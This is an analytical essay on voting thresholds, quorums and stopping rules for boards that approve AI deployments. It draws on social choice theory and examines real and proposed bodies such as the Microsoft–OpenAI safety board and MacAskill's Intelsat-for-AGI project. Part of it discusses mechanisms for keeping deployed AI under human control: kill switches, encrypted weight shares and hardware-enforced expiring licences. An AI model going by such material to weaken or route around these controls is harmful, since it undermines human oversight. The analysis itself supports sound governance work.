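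*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) argues that power measures can mislead if they ignore which coalitions are feasible, and develops measures that account for this. It describes an earlier method, which Lempp and Pitz applied to the German Bundestag in 2017, that gives a coalition less weight the further apart its two most distant parties are on a left–right scale. An AI board would need a record of past votes, or other evidence of where its governors stand, to use such weights. A new board has neither, so the equal-probability figures are most useful for comparing draft rules before any governors are appointed.

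The figures also don't account for what a governor might ask for in return for her vote, because Coleman deliberately left bargaining out. In his view, most collective decisions have fixed consequences for each member, so the winners have no prize to divide. That describes a deployment vote well if governors care only about safety, but less well if they have other interests.

### Trading consent for concessions

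Hold-up is the use of a veto to obtain something in return for consent. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why it gets worse near unanimity. If a rule requires only some members to agree, supporters can refuse anyone who asks too much and find another vote. Under unanimity they cannot replace anyone, so each member has a monopoly on something the group needs. Members can therefore gain by holding out, and the group may bargain for so long that it never reaches an agreement.

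Suppose that seven of a board's twelve governors want to release a system and would together give up at most 100 units of value to do so. The other five also consider it safe but see a chance to bargain. If release requires eight votes, the supporters need only one of the five, who can compete by asking for less until the demand is close to zero. If release requires twelve votes, the supporters need all five. If each of the five then asks for 30 units, the total of 150 exceeds the supporters' limit and the release fails, although nobody on the board thinks the system is dangerous.

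Hold-up can also happen at a threshold of eight. If four governors firmly oppose the release, the supporters have only one colleague left to persuade, and she can ask for almost the whole 100. She might want funding for her own institution, or a favourable decision for a company in her country. She can present her demand as a doubt about safety, because nobody else can observe how convincing she finds the evidence.

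Some bargaining is useful. A governor who withholds her vote until the developer fixes a security flaw is using the threshold for its intended purpose. A charter could require governors to put every condition in writing and connect it to a specific risk. This would make the crudest trades harder to hide, but a governor could still promise her vote privately in exchange for support on another matter.

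### The case for a high threshold, and a reply

Buchanan and Tullock knew about hold-up and still defended high thresholds for some decisions. They imagine a person who has to choose a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up or which side she will be on. She considers two costs:

- External costs are the losses she expects from decisions that go against her. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would harm her.
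- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of deals that never happen. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

She chooses the threshold with the lowest total. For routine public services, this threshold could be well below unanimity. For decisions that could take away people's established rights, external costs stay high until almost everyone has to agree, so a demanding rule is worth the effort. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how an owner can use their land. They see nothing special about one half and consider 51% hardly better than 49%.

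The argument for requiring a high threshold when a decision could cause severe harm relies on the person at risk having a vote. Most of the people whom an AI deployment might harm are not on the board, so a board member's veto protects them only if she cares about their losses. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that the people choosing the rule can't predict who will usually win, and they accept that their analysis fails where one group expects a lasting advantage. This assumption doesn't hold for a developer that writes its own board's charter, because the developer knows that it will usually want approval.

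Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members must agree before a group imposes a policy on everyone. He concluded that a simple majority minimises the chance that a member supports a proposal that fails or opposes one that passes, and Michael Taylor proved this in the same year. The proof assumes that each member is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, and that both outcomes are equally bad. For a member of the twelve-person board, the chance of either outcome is 38.7% at a threshold of seven, 41.9% at eight and 48.7% at ten.

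The disagreement depends largely on whether a governor loses as much from an approval she opposes as from a refusal she opposes. Let c be the first loss divided by the second. The best threshold for each value of c follows in a few steps.

1. Raising the threshold from q to q + 1 changes the result only when exactly q governors vote yes.
2. In those cases, q governors wanted approval and lose it, while 12 − q governors opposed it and escape it.
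3. A person who doesn't know which governor she will be should therefore prefer the higher threshold if c × (12 − q) is greater than q.

Seven is the best threshold if c is between 1 and 1.4, eight if between 1.4 and 2, and nine if between 2 and 3. Unanimity is best only if c is above 11. A two-thirds rule therefore suits someone who considers an unwanted approval about twice as bad as an unwanted refusal. With c = 1, the calculation gives Rae and Taylor's result, and larger values support the higher thresholds that Buchanan and Tullock wanted for dangerous decisions.

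This calculation leaves out bargaining, which would lower the best threshold. It also treats votes as statements of what governors want, whereas the jury model treats them as evidence about whether a system is safe. In the jury model, a threshold of eight was enough even when R, the ratio of expected losses, was 10. Here, a c of 10 would require eleven votes. A charter that relies on governors' expertise therefore needs a lower threshold than one meant to protect each governor's interests.

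### Two-thirds rules in a simulated parliament

*Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) uses a simulation to test how much a two-thirds rule obstructs decisions when a body splits into parties. It models 1,000 legislators who belong to a larger party, a smaller party or neither. The independents correspond to citizens chosen by lottery. The simulation ran 1,000 terms of 1,000 proposals each for every combination of party sizes, number of independents and threshold (one half, four-sevenths, three-fifths or two-thirds).

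Each proposal had a value to society, which everyone could see, and a personal value that varied by voter. Party members supported every proposal from their own side and judged all others by a common party standard. Independents used their own standards, and about a quarter of them supported a typical proposal. Efficiency was the share of proposals that passed multiplied by their average value to society.

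In one scenario, the larger party had 55% of the party seats. Under simple majority, efficiency was highest with about 160 independents, by the paper's formula. That was enough to deprive the larger party of its majority but not so many that agreement became difficult. Under the two-thirds rule, the larger party could never pass anything alone, and the smaller one could veto its proposals. Once independents held more than about 440 seats, scattered opinions replaced one party's veto as the obstacle. Almost no proposal could attract two-thirds, and efficiency fell close to zero.

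In the simulation, supermajority thresholds could match or exceed the efficiency of simple majority when one party was much larger than the other. Millar-Sáez and colleagues conclude that no threshold is best for every parliament, because the effect depends on who sits in it.

The model's main weakness for an AI board is that its worst proposal does only as much harm as its best one does good. It has no equivalent of a catastrophic release, and the risk of such a release is the main reason for a high threshold. Because the legislators never negotiate, learn or change their strategy, the model can show that a minority has a veto, but not whether that minority would demand something for its consent or settle for a compromise. The clearest lesson for a board is that a two-thirds rule can produce deadlock even when nobody is trying to obstruct.

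### Stopping a system that is already in use

A refusal usually leaves the developer free to apply again, so supporters may have to win only once. Suppose a developer applied ten times for the same unsafe system, and each time twelve board members made fresh, independent judgements that were right 70% of the time. The chance of at least one approval would be 9.1%, compared with 0.95% for a single vote. Repeated votes would be less independent in practice, but the developer would still get extra chances.

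After approval, the same threshold lets five governors block the system's withdrawal, even if the other seven have seen new evidence of danger. The unchanged approval may also come to cover uses the board did not intend, as users find new applications for the system or connect it to tools that nobody tested.

A charter can instead set a separate threshold for stopping. In the table below, all twelve governors attend, and each has a 0.7 probability of correctly judging whether the system is safe.

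| Votes needed to stop | Governors who can keep it running | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 72.4% | 0.95% |
| 7 | 6 | 88.2% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 7 | 96.1% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 8 | 99.1% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 9 | 99.8% | 50.7% |

Five is the lowest stopping threshold compatible with an approval threshold of eight. If four votes were enough to stop the system, the four governors who lost an eight-to-four vote could stop it the next day without any new evidence.

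Approvals that expire have almost the same effect as a stopping threshold of five. If permission lasts for a year and eight governors must vote to renew it, five can end the deployment by refusing, and nobody has to organise a vote to withdraw it. However, safe systems must also win each renewal vote. If governors made fresh, independent judgements each time, only 27% of safe systems would be renewed four times in a row. Governors would probably remember a good safety record and renew more often, but customers who depended on a system would still face some risk of losing it every year.

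*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a compromise for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. People affected by an agent spend tokens to support or oppose it, and a formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off. Each approval is a computing licence that expires and that the hardware can enforce, so the agent stops if nobody renews it.

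The twelve governors could use the two margins without the tokens. A system might need eight votes to start and seven to continue, so six votes against it would stop it. This would remove most unsafe systems while stopping far fewer safe ones than requiring eight votes to continue. Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose effects are reversible, and exclude catastrophic harm. For more dangerous systems, they rely on a separate safety limit that no amount of support can override.

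A low stopping threshold also lets a blocking minority extract larger concessions. Before release, the minority can withhold only expected benefits, but afterwards it can threaten existing revenue and services that people already use. A board can reduce this risk by letting a small group suspend a system for a short period, after which it resumes unless a larger group votes to stop it. The minority could then respond quickly to an emergency but could not keep a safe system offline indefinitely. None of these rules helps if the developer has published the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because the board can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

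### When there are three options

Boards often have more than two choices. Suppose the governors can choose full release, limited release to selected users, or delay, and that any option replaces the current one if at least eight governors prefer it. The board divides into three groups of four:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | full release | limited release | delay |
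| B | limited release | delay | full release |
| C | delay | full release | limited release |

Group C might object to limited release because it gives a few companies an advantage. Groups A and C prefer full to limited release, A and B prefer limited release to delay, and B and C prefer delay to full release. Each pair forms a majority of eight votes, so every option loses to another, which social choice theorists call a cycle.

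The order of the votes can then decide the outcome. Starting from delay, a chair who wants full release can first propose limited release, which wins by eight to four. She can then propose full release, which beats limited release by the same margin, and close the meeting. The board has now approved full release, even though eight governors prefer delay and would have rejected full release in a direct vote between the two. A charter can prevent this by requiring a final vote between the winning option and delay, with eight votes needed to release anything.

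A threshold of nine prevents the cycle itself. Each winning majority would leave out at most three of the twelve governors, so three majorities would leave out at most nine between them, and at least three governors would belong to all three. Those governors would each have to prefer full release to limited release, limited release to delay, and delay to full release, which no one with a consistent ranking can do.

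The same reasoning works for any number of options. With n governors and k options, cycles are impossible if the threshold is greater than n × (k − 1)/k. For twelve governors and three options, the threshold must be at least nine votes, one more than two-thirds.

The Nakamura number expresses this limit for any voting rule. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) defines it as the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. For a board of n members that needs q votes to act, it is n/(n − q), rounded up. For the twelve governors, this gives three at a threshold of seven or eight, four at nine, six at ten and twelve at eleven. Under unanimity it is infinite, because the only winning coalition includes every governor. Under a theorem that the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published in 1979, at least one option is certain to remain unbeaten, whatever consistent preferences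 the members have, only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number (Kumabe and Mihara, *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, 2011).

The extra stability comes from ignoring more of the governors' preferences. With the three groups above and a threshold of nine, no option can defeat another, so the board stays with delay even though eight governors prefer a limited release. The stricter rule is also unnecessary if every governor regards limited release as a compromise between the other two options, because nobody would then rank it last and the cycle could not arise even with a threshold of eight.

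## Which boards vote on deploying AI, and who could force or block a decision there?

The twelve governors can block a deployment only because the developer has to wait for their approval. A board's vote can't stop anyone who is able to deploy the model without it. Anyone assessing a real board therefore needs to establish first who has a working copy of the model, and what would happen if they released it without permission.

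AI companies have published much more about who reviews a model before release than about how those reviewers vote. The most detailed voting rule is in a proposal for an international project that has not been created.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a response to the UK government's request for AI safety policies. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and uses OpenAI's models in its own products. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used elsewhere. By the time of the response, they had put several models through the process, including GPT-4.

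Neither company seems to have published this board's voting threshold, quorum or number of members. If each company appointed half the members and each half voted together, any threshold above one half would give each company a veto.

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without the board's clearance and without telling users. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

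Microsoft changed its account of which model it tested in India. Fortune reported in February 2023 that people there appeared to have come across the Bing chatbot months earlier. A Microsoft statement carried by Semafor described Indian tests that began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". A spokesperson later told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. After The New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that GPT-4 was involved, according to Madhyamam. That confirmation settles which model Microsoft used, but the claim that OpenAI had advised against the test still rests on The New Yorker's reporting.

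Requiring a unanimous vote from the joint board would not have prevented the test, because Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to run it on. OpenAI could have restrained Microsoft by handing over a usable copy only after the board approved, or by agreeing in advance on a penalty large enough to deter a test without approval.

People inside a company can also avoid a review by claiming that it doesn't apply. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a 2026 lawsuit that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This is one witness's sworn account, not a court's finding. A charter can guard against this by specifying who decides whether a system needs a vote and requiring that decision in writing.

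### OpenAI's power to delay a release

OpenAI's published rules let its board stop a release, which differs from requiring the board to approve one. Under guidelines from December 2023, the board could hold back a model even if company leadership considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Entrepreneur reported that an internal advisory group first made recommendations, and leadership could then decide on the release.

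In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Fortune (2024) named four members and reported that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The Decoder wrote that the committee has this power "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether either body can delay a release alone or both must agree.

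The power to approve releases and the power to stop them can lead to different outcomes when committee members disagree. Suppose a committee of four decides by simple majority and splits two to two. If a release needs the committee's approval, the tie blocks it. If a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, the company can release the model despite the tie.

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many votes a delay requires or how many members must attend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen" by the board's committee, but this wording doesn't make the committee's consent a condition of release. OpenAI does hold models back, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, but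 the decision appears to start with management.

The rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November include no new version.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, reports that the Foundation's board has eleven members and that all but two also sit on the company's board. If the full board voted on a release and the threshold were based on all eleven seats, those two could block it by themselves only if approval required at least ten votes.

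Sometimes a body outside the company can block deployment. In June 2026, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" while GPT-5.6 was in preview, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). During that period, approval by OpenAI's board would not have been enough to give a customer the model.

### The board committees in the White House accord

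On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an external auditor. Each also committed to having an independent committee of its board of directors.

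Under the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, this committee's job is to "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The clause doesn't provide for a vote on deployment, a voting threshold or a quorum. A committee could therefore meet the accord's terms by following up a reported danger, even if the company released the model anyway.

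A company could go further and give its committee a binding vote. Anthropic, Google and the other signatories can choose different rules, and a committee with a veto and one that only reads reports would both satisfy the accord. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two committees with the same voting threshold could be voting on very different evidence.

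### Agreeing on the test before the vote

One response to this is to decide the standard itself collectively. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats the authorisation of an AI system as a problem in social choice theory. A group could vote yes or no before development starts, but people often want to make their consent conditional. For instance, they might accept software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough.

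Bachmann and colleagues divide such a decision into parts:

1. The group chooses a small set of measurements. This resembles electing a committee, because the chosen set should represent the concerns of different groups.
2. It sets a minimum standard for each measurement. Taking the median of everyone's proposals limits the influence of extreme or strategic ones.
3. Developers build and test the system. The group may then need another vote on whether the system has met the standards, because test results can be unclear.

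They know of no earlier work on choosing the measurements and the standards together, and consider this an open problem. They also want a separate authorisation for each use of a system, because people may accept one use and reject another.

The second step is closely related to the twelve governors' threshold. Suppose each governor names the highest rate of dangerous failures she would accept, and a system needs eight votes for approval. If the governors are ranked from most to least lenient, the eighth is again decisive, so her limit, the fifth-strictest of the twelve, becomes the board's standard.

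If the board fixes its standard this way in advance, a governor gains little by exaggerating. If her true limit is already among the four strictest, demanding a failure rate of zero doesn't change the result. If her true limit is the fifth-strictest, exaggerating makes the standard stricter than she wants. After the tests, governors would only have to judge whether the system met the standard, which leaves less room to trade votes for unrelated favours.

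The proposal doesn't settle who should take part. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, but exclude the company that controls it. They also question whether all stakeholders should have equal weight, since a system may affect some far more than others. A board that gives its members different numbers of votes violates the anonymity condition of May's theorem, which requires equal weight.

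### A voting rule for an international AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a board of this kind, in which one country would hold most of the votes. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines governments jointly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

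Members would invest in the project and receive votes in proportion to their share of its ownership. Companies could also invest but would have no votes.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% together |
| Countries in good standing, which have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members | 10% together |
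| Later members, including companies, which buy in stages | 23% together |

The US holds 52% of the votes, so it can pass or block most decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes.

MacAskill's summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. This makes the rule a double majority, so a group that can block either count can block the decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it greatly changes who can approve a deployment.

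### Who has two-thirds of the votes?

Approval takes two-thirds of the votes, and the US holds 52% of all equity, which is more than a third of the votes however the project counts them. The US can therefore block any deployment. The number of allies it needs to approve one depends on what total the two-thirds is taken from, which the proposal doesn't specify.

If all equity counts, approval takes 66.7%. The US and the other eight founders have 67%, so they can approve a deployment with a third of a percentage point to spare. If the other eight divided their 15% equally, each would have 1.9%, and without any one of them the group would need a yes vote from another country.

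The result changes if companies buy the whole 23% and their shares, which carry no votes, are also excluded from the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. The US then holds 52 of the remaining 77 points of equity, or 67.5%, and can approve a deployment alone.

The table shows how many points of equity the US would need from other countries in five cases. The figures are calculated from MacAskill's shares and do not include the founders' condition.

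| Who holds the 23% | What counts towards the total | Points the US needs | Points other countries can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | all equity | 14.7 | 48 |
| Companies | all equity | 14.7 | 25 |
| Companies, and countries in good standing can't vote | all equity | 14.7 | 15 |
| Companies | voting shares only | 0 | 25 |
| Nobody yet | shares issued so far | 0 | 25 |

The third and fourth rows are the extremes, though both are possible under the same two-thirds rule and the same division of equity. In the third, the US needs almost all of the other founders' equity, so each of them has a veto if they hold equal shares, while in the fourth none of them can stop the US.

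The last row may matter most in practice, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the US would start with two-thirds of the votes and lose that position only as other countries bought in. The US has two-thirds by itself whenever the other counted shares total no more than 26 points, half of its own share.

MacAskill's wording supports both ways of counting. His summary gives the US "52% of votes", which is correct only if all equity counts. But the draft treaty sets the threshold at two-thirds of "vote share", and companies have no votes.

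The proposal also leaves unclear whether the countries in good standing can vote. It gives them equity and ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of them would not be members. The project's board of governors would consist only of countries with more than 1% of the investment. Half of the group's 10% would be divided equally among its countries and half according to population. In a group of 150 countries, one with a sixth of the group's people would receive 0.87%, too little for a seat even if the project treated this equity as an investment.

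Some founders could also miss out on a seat. The proposal doesn't specify how the eight would divide their 15%. An equal split would put them all above the 1% threshold, but a split by size of economy would leave New Zealand well below it.

The proposal sets no meeting quorum either. If the project counted only the votes cast, the US could reach two-thirds alone whenever the countries voting against it held 26 points or less.

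### What the founders' condition adds

A deployment needs the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it, however little equity they have. Even if the US has two-thirds of the votes by itself, it needs five of the other eight founders to agree.

In that case, the founders' condition is the only real check on the US. If each founder is equally likely to vote either way, Coleman's measure of the power to prevent action is 100% for the US and 37.6% for each of the others. Without the condition, the others' figure would be zero.

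The condition also matters if every share counts and only countries buy the 23%. If one later member bought 15 percentage points, it and the US would together hold 67%, and under the draft treaty they could approve a deployment that all eight other founders opposed. MacAskill encourages China to join, so that member could be a country whose interests differ sharply from the other founders'.

Under the draft treaty, the holders of two-thirds of the votes can make major decisions, which include deploying models, amending the treaty, and deciding whether a country is in good standing. If the US alone held two-thirds, it could rewrite the voting rule or remove countries from the group that receives the 10%. To protect the other founders, the treaty would need to require their agreement for amendments as well as deployments.

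Another weakness is that the treaty doesn't clearly separate major decisions from ordinary ones. It lists "when to deploy a model" as major, but doesn't specify whether this covers an updated version or a wider group of users, or who settles such questions. If settling them were an ordinary decision, the US could reclassify a deployment as ordinary by simple majority and then approve it alone.

Withdrawing a model is not on the list of major decisions. If it counts as an ordinary decision, the US can withdraw any model it likes and can keep one running even if every other member wants it withdrawn.

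### Making the vote binding

MacAskill would supplement voting with an agreement that members won't train an AI model using more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approves. A country that disliked the result of a vote would then have no comparable model of its own to release. This deals with the problem that the joint board faced in India, if members keep the agreement and can detect cheating.

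The project would also contract development out to one or more companies, which might be able to use a model without permission. To guard against this and a takeover by the US, MacAskill wants to encrypt the weights, if that is technically feasible, and give each founder a part of them. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. This applies the founders' condition through cryptography, so a founder with 52% of the votes still could not run an encrypted model alone.

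The protection weakens once someone decrypts the weights to use them. Anyone who controls the computers could then try to copy the weights, and the founders cannot withdraw consent for a copy they don't know about.

The last safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the US. Every founding country's leader would have access to the switches. If one leader could use them alone, any founder could stop a model after its approval. This would restrain the US, but it would also give each founder great bargaining power over a working service. MacAskill accepts that the US might refuse this arrangement, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

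The draft treaty omits both the divided weights and the kill switches, so a government that signed it as written would have the voting rule without the means to enforce it.

### How the original Intelsat voted

The original Intelsat had a rule that meant the US needed allied support, however large its share of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 interim agreements, which gave each country votes according to its expected use of the satellites. The US began with 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% between them, and the agreements guaranteed the US at least 50.5%.

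The US could therefore win any simple majority vote, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the US also needed some support from Europe. This rule avoids the problem with MacAskill's two-thirds requirement, because the US could not supply the additional votes itself, however large its own share.

The two rules are otherwise similar. The original members other than the US had 39.9% of the votes at the start, so the US needed about 31% of their votes. If all equity counts and countries buy the 23%, Intelsat for AGI would require the US to win 14.7 of the other 48 points, also about 31%.

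Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some important decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, needed only 8.5% in addition to the US votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply exactly that, so the European countries could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

Lowering the vote threshold after a deadline works well for a satellite launch, because everyone loses if the project stands still. In a vote on a dangerous AI system, supporters could bring a weak case, wait for the deadline to pass and win with fewer votes. A deployment board could instead order more tests when the deadline passes and keep the threshold the same.

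Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The formal rules may still have influenced those agreements, since everyone knew who would win a vote, but the record can't show how well the thresholds would have worked in serious disputes.

The US gave up its dominant position in 1973, when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones and capped its share at 40%, however much it used the system. If MacAskill's project had the same cap and counted votes as a share of all equity, the US could still block a deployment, but to approve one it would need 26.7 percentage points from others, instead of 14.7 without the cap.

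MacAskill copies this two-stage approach. His interim treaty would require members to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought explains that in the 1960s the US gave up some later influence in return for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. Its allies might find that bargain worse with AGI, because if the most important deployments happen in the first few years, the US will have made those decisions before anyone renegotiates its share.

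### Why give one country so many votes?

MacAskill gives the US a majority mainly because he thinks it would refuse to join otherwise. The US leads in AI, and he expects the most likely alternative to an international project to be one that the US dominates completely. The majority also speeds up ordinary decisions, because the US can make them alone. The two-thirds rule and the founders' condition are meant to constrain the US when the stakes are highest.

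He prefers this to a project led by the United Nations, which he considers more legitimate but less feasible and more prone to stalemate in the Security Council. He admits that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. The weights follow investment, not exposure to harm, so they don't fit the reason Bachmann and colleagues give for unequal votes. A poor country might face the same danger from a model as Japan but would have almost no say in the model's release.

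The smaller founders also have influence beyond their equity. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and MacAskill suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment. Forethought notes that the US depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. This dependence could help the smaller founders negotiate better voting rules at the start, and make the US reluctant to override them later. It protects them less reliably than a written veto would, because the US could build its own supply chain or buy enough chips in advance.

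MacAskill is unsure about his proposal, which he describes as work in progress that he does not plan to continue. He only tentatively considers an international project desirable. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He is more confident that someone should work out a good design in advance, in case governments suddenly want one.

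He also expects many of the details to be wrong, and the voting rule is very sensitive to them. If the other eight founders held 14% of the equity instead of 15%, the nine founders would hold 66% in total and could no longer approve a deployment on their own when all equity counts.

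## What happens when governors are absent?

Boards often meet with members missing. A governor may be ill or travelling, a seat may be vacant, or someone may stay away to influence the result. A rule that counts all seats gives an absence the same effect as a no vote, while one that counts only governors present leaves absentees out of the total, provided at least seven governors attend. Which rule works better depends mostly on why governors are absent.

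### Absence by chance

Suppose nine of the twelve governors favour approval and three oppose it. Each attends with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and votes as she would at a full meeting.

Under the seat count, at least eight of the nine supporters must attend. All nine attend with probability 0.8^9 = 13.4%, and exactly eight attend with probability 9 × 0.8^8 × 0.2 = 30.2%. The board therefore approves 43.6% of the time.

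Under the attendance count, the number of supporters needed also depends on how many opponents come.

| Opponents present | Chance of this | Supporters needed | Chance that enough come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 7 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 6 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 6 | 91.4% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives 93.8%. The same method works for other divisions of the board.

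| Governors in favour | Result at a full meeting | Approved, seat count | Approved, attendance count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | refused | 0% | 3.2% |
| 7 | refused | 0% | 16.5% |
| 8 | approved | 16.8% | 56.1% |
| 9 | approved | 43.6% | 93.8% |
| 10 | approved | 67.8% | 98.1% |

Under the seat count, the board never approves a system that it would refuse at full attendance, but it blocks most systems that eight or nine governors support. Under the attendance count, it approves far more of those systems, but also about one in six of the systems that only seven governors support.

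To weigh the two errors, we again assume that each governor judges a system correctly 70% of the time and that R, the ratio of expected losses, is 10. With 80% attendance, the seat count approves 33.0% of safe systems and 0.21% of unsafe ones, while the attendance count approves 63.1% of safe systems and 1.35% of unsafe ones. The expected loss per system is 0.55 under the seat count and 0.40 under the attendance count, compared with 0.30 when everyone attends. The seat count has the lower expected loss only if R is above about 26.

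The attendance count does well in this model because the evidence lies in the lead of yes votes over no votes, and a lead of three is enough when R is 10. At meetings of seven to twelve governors, requiring two-thirds of those present gives the smallest possible lead of at least three, except at eleven, where it requires one vote more than necessary. Under the seat count, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, so a governor's illness counts as evidence that the system is dangerous.

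By the same reasoning, three governors who all vote yes would be enough, and the meeting quorum of seven would have no purpose. The quorum must therefore be there to guard against absences that are not random. If the chair calls a vote while all the board's biosecurity experts are at a conference, the people most likely to object are missing, and the other governors' votes don't make up for that.

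### Staying away on purpose

Suppose that six governors support a deployment, three oppose it and three are ill. If the nine who are well all vote, the motion passes six to three under the attendance count. It also passes if one or two opponents leave. But if all three leave, they block the motion, because only six governors remain, one short of the quorum.

Corte-Real and Pereira (2002), in *The voter who wasn't there*, identify this as a case of the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a result she prefers by not voting. They trace it to the turnout conditions in real referendum rules, which are meant to make the result representative. They prove that no rule can guarantee a representative result when people may abstain, unless it is based on specific assumptions about what the abstainers want. They advise designers to decide first how to interpret an abstention and then derive the rule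 from that.

The seat count treats every absent governor as opposed, while the attendance count treats absentees as if they would have divided in roughly the same way as those present. The latter is reasonable if three governors are ill but plainly wrong if three have walked out. Zwart (2007), in *Fixing the quorum*, shows that a referendum quorum can be set so that the result matches what the whole population prefers. A board would still have to find the right quorum, which could change with the reasons for absence.

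In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) coined the term "quorum paradox" for the way a quorum can reduce turnout below a level it would otherwise have exceeded. The same happens with the twelve governors, of whom nine would attend if there were no quorum but only six remain when the quorum is seven.

In one model, two parties spend money to bring supporters to the polls without knowing what share of the public is on their side. In a numerical example with no quorum, both parties spend equally, expected turnout is 50%, and the reform has an even chance of passing, but higher quorums change these results.

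| Quorum | Who campaigns | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 16.3% | both parties | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | reformers only | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | reformers only | 35% | 43% |
| above 49.1% | nobody | 0% | 0% |

At a quorum of 25%, the opponents save their money and hope that turnout will be too low. The reformers spend enough to bring out about 62% of their supporters, so they reach the quorum alone if at least 0.25/0.62, or about 40%, of the public supports the reform. In the model, every level of support is equally likely, so this happens about 60% of the time. The quorum makes the reform more likely to pass, although people usually expect a quorum to protect the status quo.

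Herrera and Mattozzi calculate that a designer who wants a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half of it. In their example, the right quorum for a turnout of 40% is 12%. This advice suits a public campaign better than a board, because governors don't need a party to get them to attend, and a quorum of three or four would let a very small group authorise a deployment.

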